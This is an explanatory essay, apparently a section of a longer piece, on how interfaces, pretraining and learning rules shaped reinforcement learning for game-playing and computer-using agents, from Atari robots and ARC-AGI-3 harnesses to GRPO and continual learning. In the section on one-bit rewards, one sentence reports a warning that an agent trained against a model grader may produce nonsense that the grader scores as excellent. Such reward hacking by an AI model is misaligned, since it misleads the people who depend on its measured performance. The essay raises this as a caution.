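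The system takes about 165 milliseconds from showing a picture to completing a joystick movement, not counting the time the network needs to decide. This is roughly a person's reaction time. At 15 decisions a second, the agent makes two or three more decisions before the first one takes effect. The picture alone doesn't show which movements are still pending, so the agent also receives a summary of its recent actions. This changes the observations, but the learning rule remains close to DQN's, with a replay memory, a target network, multi-step returns and a small chance of random actions.

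The agent learned all six games the team tried: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted about five and a half hours, and the results were consistent over four or five runs per game. In total the robots played for nearly 145 hours without anyone intervening. Javed and colleagues report average reward per step and don't compare it with human scores, so the experiment shows that the agents learn reliably but not how well they play by the usual standards.

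They then moved trained agents to a second robot built to the same design. The agents did worse in all six games, especially those that depend on precise timing. In Pong, the agent moved its paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The pictures, the list of actions and the reward were nominally the same, so tiny mechanical differences were enough to make a trained policy perform worse. In Pong and Kangaroo, the team also let the agents continue learning on the second robot, and their performance improved, so the learning rule could adjust to the new joystick.

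### ARC-AGI-3 and what an agent can remember

ARC-AGI-3 shows a similar effect with a language model, although here the actions stayed the same. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests for AI. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it, usually over several levels. After each action, a model receives the current level number and the new picture as text, so it doesn't need to interpret an image or react quickly.

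Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve all of the games.

Each model plays through a harness, the software that passes it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The harness matters a great deal because the model's parameters don't change during a game, so information from earlier in the game is lost unless it is in the text the model receives with the next request.

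OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some short notes, but the harness removed the oldest ones once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of removing old entries, used compaction, which summarises a long record. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

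OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published the day the model launched in September 2026, reports results on a semi-private set of games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long records.

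| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results for each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. The model, games and controls were the same for both harnesses, and only the management of the model's context (the text it receives) differed. With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each action. When its earlier reasoning was available, it did almost as well at the lowest effort setting as at the highest. The better memory also reduced the cost, from about $26,000 for the 62.7% run to about $19,000 for the 99.9% run.

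This changes the observations, because the agent's earlier thoughts are part of its input, but what the agent can see of the game stays the same. The Standard harness provides everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, so removing it puts the model in a situation it hasn't trained for, much like moving an Atari agent to a second robot. The effect might be smaller for a model trained to keep its own notes.

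TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the better model added 55 points and the better harness another 37. The headline is only partly right, because the model accounts for more of the improvement than the harness does. Since scores can't exceed 100%, the harness might have contributed more on a harder test.

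Other harnesses have produced similar results with an older model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. These results are comparable with Astra's only if the harnesses offer the same help, and some provide much more than memory. In another test by ARC Prize, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and programs to predict how guards would move. The people who set the human baseline did not have these tools.

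With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. It keeps the Standard one partly because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it.

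### Does needing a good interface show a weak learning rule?

A good interface often contains part of the solution. A list of buttons shows which parts of a screen respond to clicks, and a controller that aims for a target angle already brakes at the right time. One could argue that the interface only seems to be the hard part because the learning rule is weak, and that an agent with a better rule would learn to find the buttons and time the braking without this help.

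The Humanoid results are good evidence for this view. The shaped actions were torques multiplied by suitable constants, so most of the difference between 7,554 and 67 points came from getting the scale right, which is not a deep problem of perception or action. A learning rule that fails unless an engineer chooses these constants is fragile. The raw observations were also complete, so a better rule could in principle have found what it needed in them. Park and colleagues name both better algorithms and automatic shaping as ways to deal with unshaped environments.

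People can adjust to an unfamiliar joystick within minutes, which seems to support the same conclusion, but they don't start with a raw interface either. Evolution has done a good deal of environment shaping for us by giving us muscles and reflexes that handle many details of movement without conscious control. Javed and colleagues compare their motor's protective reflex to a human reflex that prevents too much tension in muscles and tendons.

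Learning rules also can't make up for missing information. Suppose a reward comes only after five exact clicks, and nothing on the screen or in the agent's experience makes one pixel more promising than another. Even a rule that never repeated a failed attempt would need about 3 × 10²⁹ attempts on average. To do better, the agent would need more information from its observations, its prior knowledge or more frequent rewards.

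Needing a better interface therefore suggests a weak learning rule only if the agent already had the necessary information and couldn't use it. This was true of Humanoid, but not of an Atari agent that couldn't see which joystick movements had yet to take effect, so adding its recent actions to the observations was a reasonable solution. ARC-AGI-3 falls between these cases because the Standard harness deletes useful reasoning, but a model can write some of it down first. Astra's lead over Sol suggests that better models need less help from the harness.

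A web page seen as pixels is also a mixed case. The picture shows the shape and label of every button, but a new agent cannot tell from the picture alone that such shapes respond to clicks.

Researchers would have to test several learning rules on several interfaces to separate the two explanations. Carmack's experiments with delay come closest, and the best rule there depended on the interface. Park and colleagues have released unshaped versions of their tasks that would make broader tests possible. The choice of tasks matters because, as Wolgast and Nieße warn, designers can fit an environment too closely to the algorithm they used while designing it. A better rule could then score lower because the interface was built for an older one.

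## Why did learning from reward spread to general computer tasks only after language pretraining?

Learning from reward needs attempts that sometimes succeed, and pretraining gives an agent some chance of success before it has received any reward. In 2016 OpenAI had an interface that let agents use almost any computer program, and learning rules similar to those companies use today. Yet agents that started from scratch learned little beyond fast games and toy web pages. Since then, companies have added language pretraining, but they also use far more computing power and let agents reason in words before acting. Experiments in Minecraft help separate the effects of these changes.

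### A keyboard, a mouse and a thousand environments

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes software that connects an agent to a remote desktop. The agent receives the screen's pixels up to 60 times a second and sends back keyboard and mouse events. It needs no access to a program's code, so in principle it can play any game, edit a spreadsheet or browse the web. The first release had about a thousand environments, most of them small browser games.

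OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it said "would be a major step towards general intelligence". Jack Clark, who worked there, announced the launch in his newsletter and took the project as a sign that AI companies would now compete over environments and computation more than over fixed datasets (Clark, 2016, *Issue 19*).

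The first results suggested that the interface worked. In an hour, an agent learned to play Pong running at four times the usual speed and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People playing at that speed scored −11. Agents also learned several racing games and coped with delays averaging about 150 milliseconds over the public internet.

Web pages were harder. OpenAI had built 80 small browser tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In some of them, agents couldn't find the reward by exploring but could learn the task by imitating recordings of people. OpenAI had already found it extremely useful to start with imitation and then switch to reward, so it had a small version of the later recipe in 2016.

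Although every task used the same interface, only 100 of the 1,000 browser games came with a reward. A separate program had to read the score from the screen, and every game displayed it differently. Most websites have no score to read.

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained agents on web tasks with both imitation and reward, and the agents completed a range of them. But they concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*). According to *AgentStudio* (2024), the early agents that learned from reward also struggled to generalize beyond their training environments.

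OpenAI knew that its agents lacked prior knowledge, and wrote in the launch post that they begin every task from scratch and "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". The company expected them to acquire knowledge of the world by practising many different tasks, but most of that knowledge eventually came from human writing.

### Three explanations from people who were there

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on OpenAI's web agent, now thinks the project was "way too early". He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent clicking at random on web pages finds too few rewards to learn from, however much computation it uses, and that it first needs the representations a language model acquires in pretraining. He also considers the whole effort to reach general intelligence through games a misstep, because he wanted a system that could do work like an accountant's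 and couldn't see how games would lead to one.

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao similarly argues that researchers concentrated first on algorithms, then on environments, and hardly at all on prior knowledge, which turned out to matter most. But language pretraining alone didn't solve the problem. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures. The model took millions of steps to get better at a single game, and what it learned didn't transfer to another.

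Yao thinks the remaining step was to let the model reason before it acts. A player might think that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon could be in the locked chest, and that the chest is in the cabinet. These thoughts don't change the game, but they lead to a better next move. In reinforcement learning terms, thoughts are extra actions, which should make a task harder. Choosing at random between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million, earns $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that average to zero. A pretrained model avoids this problem because it has learned from human writing which thoughts tend to be useful.

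Yao's explanation therefore combines a new action space with prior knowledge, and each depends on the other. Being able to write any thought doesn't help a network that picks words at random. He concludes that the learning algorithm might be "the most trivial part" once the action space and prior knowledge are right.

Casey Chu, who helped build OpenAI's computer-using system ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, puts more weight on scale. The team's code name for the computer-use part was "World of Bits 2". In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, he guesses that the company used about 100,000 times as much computation as in 2017, counting pretraining and reinforcement learning together. But he also says the model had to be able to complete basic tasks before it could start learning from reward, and that getting it to understand web pages well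 enough took two or three years.

More computation usually brings more prior knowledge, because companies spend much of their computation on pretraining. With 100,000 times as much practice and no pretraining, the agents of 2017 would have had trillions of trials instead of tens of millions. By the calculation in the previous section, that is about enough for an agent clicking at random to find a reward that takes five correct clicks on ordinary buttons. A task with ten such clicks would take more than 10²⁴ trials. More computation would therefore have helped with short tasks, but hardly with longer ones such as booking a flight.

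*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of pretraining more directly. Its agents used only screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse on MiniWob++, an extended version of OpenAI's small browser tasks. The network first learned to turn pictures of web pages into simplified page code, then learned the tasks from human demonstrations. It scored 66.5, compared with 17.1 for the same network without this pretraining. The finished agent was the first to beat human crowdworkers on these tasks using only pixels. Because both scores came from learning by imitation, the comparison shows that pretraining makes the interface easier to use but is weaker evidence about learning from reward.

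Prior knowledge can come from human demonstrations instead of language, at least for toy tasks. In 2022, Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with about 2.4 million demonstrations and reached human-level average performance on MiniWob++ (*A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*). But no company could record that many demonstrations for every program people use, while human writing already describes most of those programs.

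### Minecraft with and without prior knowledge

In Minecraft, the player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world. The first tools, made from wood, let the player mine stone and then iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. A skilled player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to make a diamond tool.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) gave its agent the ordinary human controls for Minecraft, with 20 decisions a second. To collect one log, a player already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that presses the button at random half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. Even if it faced a tree for a full hour of play, which is 72,000 steps, its chance would be at most about 1 in 16 trillion.

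The internet has many Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore hired people to play while a program recorded their actions. A network trained on about 2,000 hours of these recordings learned to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. The researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second network to predict each action from the earlier frames alone.

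The second network chopped down trees and sometimes built a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 actions. It made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players, but it had enough skill for reward learning to improve. Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of the early game and then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting network made the pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute games. An agent that started with random parameters and learned only from reward almost never collected a log.

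The game, controls and rewards were the same for both agents, so the comparison is unusually good evidence that prior knowledge made the difference. The learning rule differed only in that it penalised the pretrained agent for moving too far from its original behaviour, so that it wouldn't forget how to mine iron while still learning to collect wood.

An agent can also reach diamonds without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. But its designers had simplified the controls. Crafting an item took one action instead of a series of mouse movements, and blocks broke faster, so the agent didn't have to hold a button for as long. These changes removed much of the problem that had stopped the random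 agent in the VPT experiments.

The learning rule probably helped too. DreamerV3 learns mostly by predicting what it will observe next, so it can learn even when it receives no reward. It therefore differs from VPT in its controls, its prior knowledge and its learning rule.

Dreamer 4 returned to mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three stages, using only recorded games:

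1. The network learns to predict how the picture will change after each action.
2. It learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards.
3. It plays inside its own predictions, and learning from reward improves its policy there.

Dreamer 4 doesn't play the real game until the researchers test it. On rare occasions it found diamonds, which took over 20,000 actions. It did much better than the version of VPT that learned only from recordings, with a hundredth of the data. The first stage can use videos without recorded actions, as long as a small share of the videos have them.

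| Agent | Prior knowledge | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network from the VPT experiments | None | Mouse and keyboard | Almost never collected a log |
| VPT with reward learning | 70,000 hours of video | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond tools |
| DreamerV3 | None | Simplified | Diamonds in every training run |
| Dreamer 4 | A hundredth of VPT's data | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds, without practice in the real game |

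Simpler controls and prior knowledge can partly replace each other, because both make the first reward easier to reach. Dreamer 4 learned more than VPT from much less recorded play, which counts against Yao's view that the algorithm is trivial once the rest is right.

### How reward changes a language model

A language model is already a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its actions are the tokens it can write next, each with a certain probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, adjusts those probabilities as follows:

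1. The model receives a task whose result a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer.
2. It writes a group of attempts. These differ because it chooses each token partly by chance.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage, or how much better it did than the rest of the group.
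5. It makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and the tokens in the worse ones less likely. As in PPO, clipping limits how far one update can go.

The advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. A failed one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the mistakes in a successful attempt along with the good ideas. Over many groups of attempts, the good ideas should be reinforced more than the mistakes, because they appear more often in successes than in failures.

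The group average replaces the separate network that PPO usually trains to estimate the expected return, which saves memory. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards despite the computation spent on the attempts.

The chance that a group of eight contains at least one success and one failure is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

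| Chance of success per attempt | Groups that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% |
| (1/2)⁶⁰, as for the log in Minecraft | About 1 group in 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

A model that solves one problem in a hundred can still learn, although more than nine-tenths of its groups of attempts are wasted. If it solves only one in 10,000, the same training takes a great deal of compute. Engineers can use larger groups, reward partial progress or start with easier tasks, and practice on easier tasks may raise the chance of success on harder ones. But the model has to succeed at something first, and pretraining makes this possible for a very wide range of tasks at once.

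DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* later that year, made this method famous. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to GRPO without first imitating worked solutions that people had selected. DeepSeek rewarded it for giving the right answer in the right format. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, its score rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its solutions also grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

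R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through, so DeepSeek gave R1 some readable examples to imitate before training it on rewards. Even R1-Zero relied on more than reward to learn mathematics, because its pretraining data included a great deal of human mathematics. Its initial score of 15.6% was low for a competitor but very high for an agent before any training on rewards.

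### Does reward add new abilities?

R1's improvement could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it became more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tried to distinguish these by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

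pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training on rewards, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves each problem at least once, for an average of 99.7%, while the trained model can't do better than 50%. Training has made the model more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

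Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with rewards did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had enough attempts. Several learning algorithms gave similar results. But imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. On this evidence, reward mostly helps a model choose among solutions that pretraining has already made possible.

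Some of the original models' extra successes could be lucky guesses. The answers in that mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and, for most of those problems, found at least one with valid reasoning. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass tests.

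Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model did better than the original even when both were allowed many attempts, and it solved some kinds of problem on which the original had failed every time. It improved most where the original had been weakest. Where the original was already strong, the results looked more like those of Yue and colleagues.

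GRPO can't learn from a task at which every attempt fails. The model may have learned the necessary steps on easier problems and then combined them, or it may have had a small chance of success on these tasks from the beginning. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of around 1%, which is enough for long training to produce some successes and reinforce them. This second possibility makes the dispute partly a matter of definition, since a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem has that ability only in a very weak sense.

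Short training on familiar problems seems mostly to turn models' rare successes into reliable ones, while long training on varied problems can also expand their abilities. Neither paper tested training on the scale that the largest AI companies use, so it remains unclear how much larger training runs could expand those abilities.

### Words as a common interface

Language also lets people tell an agent what they want. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence could not rely on language for this. OpenAI pointed out in 2016 that nobody could explain the rules of a new board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. A language model can read the rules, and although it still needs rewards in training, it doesn't need a new reward function for each new task.

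DeepMind's Gato, presented in 2022, had already converted words, images, joystick presses and robot arm movements into a common format, sequences of tokens, so that one network could learn 604 tasks. But it learned by imitation, and many of its examples came from separate agents that had each used reinforcement learning on a single task. The common format let one network combine those skills, though Gato had far less general knowledge to apply to an unfamiliar task than later language models do.

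DeepMind's SIMA 2, presented in November 2025, uses the Gemini model to play 3D games. It sees the screen and controls a virtual keyboard and mouse, as Universe agents did, but it can also follow instructions in words and reason about its goals. After learning from human play, it can practise in a new game on tasks that Gemini invents and scores. A pretrained model can therefore supply part of the environment as well as part of the agent, which reduces the shortage of rewards that limited Universe.

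ChatGPT agent can read web pages as text, click on them in a graphical browser, run commands in a terminal and call APIs, and these tools share the same files. To book a restaurant, it might search for reviews in the text browser, then use the graphical one to look at pictures of the food and find a free table. The developers didn't specify when to use each tool. The model learned to switch between them through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing tasks correctly and efficiently. But in 2025 it still had difficulty choosing a date from a calendar menu.

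OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, shows how quickly such agents improved. It checks the files and settings an agent leaves behind, so the agent can use any method that works. When the benchmark appeared in April 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. In September 2025 Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version. Better pretraining and harnesses contributed to this rise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from reward.

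Training these agents requires many tasks that a program can grade. Edward Sun, another member of the ChatGPT agent team, said the team could reliably improve the model on a task if they could judge the result. They ran hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, and keeping the training stable was one of their biggest problems. His colleague Isa Fulford called the amount of data for reinforcement learning "minuscule" compared with pretraining. However, each task takes work to design and check.

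Companies now buy such environments from one another. A typical one might be a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, with a set of tasks and an automatic check for each. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Clark correctly predicted in 2016 that AI companies would compete over environments, although they needed the static datasets first.

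### What was missing in 2016

The history of computer use doesn't fit the claim that perception and action are the hard part, if "perception and action" means the inputs and outputs that designers give an agent. Years before agents could do much with a universal interface, Universe offered them the same screen, keyboard and mouse that people use, and it worked well enough for an agent to beat people at fast Pong.

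The claim is much more plausible if perception includes knowing what a menu is and what will probably happen after a click. But that is prior knowledge, like the knowledge people couldn't use in the disguised game, and a new interface alone would not have provided it.

The rule for learning from reward doesn't seem to have been the missing part either. GRPO is a policy gradient method with a convenient way of judging whether a result is better than expected, and researchers were using policy gradients in the early 1990s. But pretraining also changes a network's parameters, and learning from trillions of words required its own advances in algorithms and network design. Someone who counts those advances as part of the learning rule can fairly say that better learning made the difference.

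Patel raises a more basic objection on behalf of Richard Sutton, that animals make sense of the world without reading anything first, so a good enough algorithm should be able to look at a computer screen and work out what is going on. Karpathy answers that animals don't start from nothing because evolution prepared them, and he compares pretraining to a crude version of that process. Patel replies, much as Cannell does, that because the genome is small, evolution must mainly have supplied a way of learning.

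Karpathy partly accepts this. He thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge and, separately, builds the circuits that let it learn from the text in its context. He would like to keep those circuits and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects makes agents worse at tasks unlike anything on the internet. If he is right, some of what looks like prior knowledge in today's agents is really an ability to learn that they acquired from text instead of reward.

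## Are better learning rules still needed?

Better learning rules are probably still needed for agents that have to keep learning after training, and for robots and other agents that can't easily get much practice. Language models need them less urgently, because they can make millions of attempts at tasks that a program grades. The best evidence that better rules are needed comes from experiments in which agents fail despite having suitable observations and actions.

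### Networks that stop learning

Most neural networks learn during a training phase and then stop. A chatbot's parameters, for example, stay the same while people use it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues tested whether standard networks could keep learning indefinitely.

The first test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A network had to learn to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses, from 600 small pictures of each. After a test on 100 new pictures of each kind, it moved on to another pair. The 1,000 kinds of picture make about half a million pairs. Later pairs are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a fall in scores means that the network has become worse at learning.

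The network got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it was at best slightly better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels. Dohare and colleagues call this decline in the ability to learn new things "loss of plasticity". It is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge.

PPO had the same problem when it controlled a simulated robot ant that earned reward for moving forwards. When the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO learned to walk on the first floor but did worse and worse on later ones. When the friction never changed, its performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Even on an unchanging floor, an agent's experience changes as its behaviour does, so reinforcement learning always involves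 some continual learning.

A poor interface can't explain the collapse, because the ant's observations, actions and reward stayed the same and PPO had already used them successfully. The researchers found that many of the networks' units (artificial neurons) had become dormant, and some gave the same output whatever the input. Such a unit tends to stay that way because training can't correct it. Other units had become nearly redundant, and the connections between units had grown stronger. A new network starts with small random connections that make its units different from one another, and ordinary training gradually removes that variety.

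Continual backpropagation puts some of it back. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how each connection contributed to an error. The new version adds three steps:

1. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the next layer.
2. From time to time it selects the least useful unit in a layer, leaving out any that it replaced recently.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming connections and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately change what the network does.

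The estimate of usefulness is:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total strength of its outgoing connections. If u is 0.2, h is 0.5 and Σ|w| is 2, then the new u is 0.208. Replacements are rare. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 updates.

| Test | Ordinary training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ImageNet pictures | Close to a linear network, or worse, by the 2,000th task | Best of the methods tested over 5,000 tasks |
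| Learning 100 kinds of picture, five at a time | 5% less accurate at the end than a network retrained from scratch | No loss of plasticity |
| Ant with changing friction | Worse after each change | Little or no loss |
| Ant with constant friction | Collapses after about 3 million steps | Still improving after 50 million steps |

L2 regularization, a much older method that pulls every connection slightly towards zero, also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks. The success of such a simple method fits the view that the learning rule is small. But the network that learned 100 kinds of picture already used L2 regularization and still lost plasticity. On the ant with constant friction, L2 kept the connections so weak that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour. Adam, the default optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, made the loss of plasticity worse in some tests, which short tests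 alone would not have shown.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that loss of plasticity may also explain "primacy bias", the harm that early learning can do to later learning. BBF's periodic resets on Atari address a similar problem, but less selectively than replacing one unit at a time.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to the largest language models. Dohare and colleagues could not test them because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In a test with handwritten digits, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, although the largest lost some too. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites several proposed causes of this loss, including dormant neurons, "spectral collapse" and curvature, which is how sharply the error changes as the parameters move.

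### A world bigger than the agent

Javed and Sutton give a more general reason why agents must keep learning. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Two equally complex agents can't hold complete models of each other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

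Suppose an agent can store only one number as its estimate of the temperature, and it moves each month between a place where it is 10 degrees and a place where it is 30. The best fixed estimate is 20, which is always wrong by 10 degrees. An agent that keeps updating its estimate is wrong only for a short time after each move.

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. He wants agents that can likewise replace something they have relied on for years. The Atari agents that adjusted to a second joystick by continuing to learn are a modest example.

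Language models can also adapt without changing their parameters, by using the text in their context, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. The big world hypothesis is a good argument for adapting, but it doesn't show that agents must do so by changing their parameters. Javed accepts that context is useful but wants agents to change their parameters too. One reason to want both is that a context has a limited length.

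Companies can also update a model after release. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that collects data from many users and updates its model on all of it together. This doesn't help much if one person wants to teach their own copy something specific. Updating the whole model on a single example damages what it already knows, so Javed considers continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap" and not just a practical deployment problem.

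Sutton proposes to fix forgetting by giving every parameter its own step size, which controls how far it moves in an update, and having the agent learn those step sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the parts of the network that need changing. He would combine this with continual backpropagation. He calls forgetting "totally curable", but he has not yet built the full combination, which he hopes to do over the next couple of years.

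A simulator is another way to give an agent more experience, and the interviewers noted that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator when it differs from the road. He would prefer an agent that builds its own model of the world and corrects it from experience. The learning rule would then do some of the environment shaping that people do now, which would make it harder to design.

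### One bit per attempt

If the only feedback on an attempt is pass or fail, it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin flip. It carries less if the result is easy to predict. With p as the chance of success, the average is:

information = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 bits |
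| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model can learn from every token. The next token provides up to about 16 bits early in training and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of it. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. An attempt at a hard maths problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a task that takes a person an hour and a half, an agent might write a million tokens before it receives that one bit. The essay estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

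Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar comparison in a 2016 talk. He said that if intelligence is a cake, learning to predict without labels is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He based the proportions on how much feedback each kind of learning provides, from a few bits for an occasional reward to millions of bits for predicting video. Companies later trained language models with roughly these proportions of the three kinds of learning.

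In his interview with Patel, Karpathy describes reward learning as "sucking supervision through a straw", because an agent may work for minutes and then apply the one bit from the final result to everything it did. GRPO does this by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage. A person who had solved the problem would go back over the solution and work out which steps had helped. Engineers can have another language model grade each step, but Karpathy warns that an agent trained this way may find nonsense that the grader mistakes for an excellent answer.

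A reply to both is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model can learn in pretraining is trivial, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, while success or failure nearly always matters to the task. A few bits can also be enough if the model already knows a lot. Suppose pretraining gives it a million possible approaches to a problem, one of which works. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. An agent that starts from nothing also has to learn what the approaches are.

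This helps explain why reward learning works so well after pretraining. The Oxford essay suggests that it may also make progress narrower. Models learned about fashion and Ming dynasty politics from pretraining, though nobody was aiming for either, whereas reward may mostly improve the skills that companies choose to train. This is a hypothesis, but ProRL's results suggest that long training on varied tasks can broaden a model's abilities.

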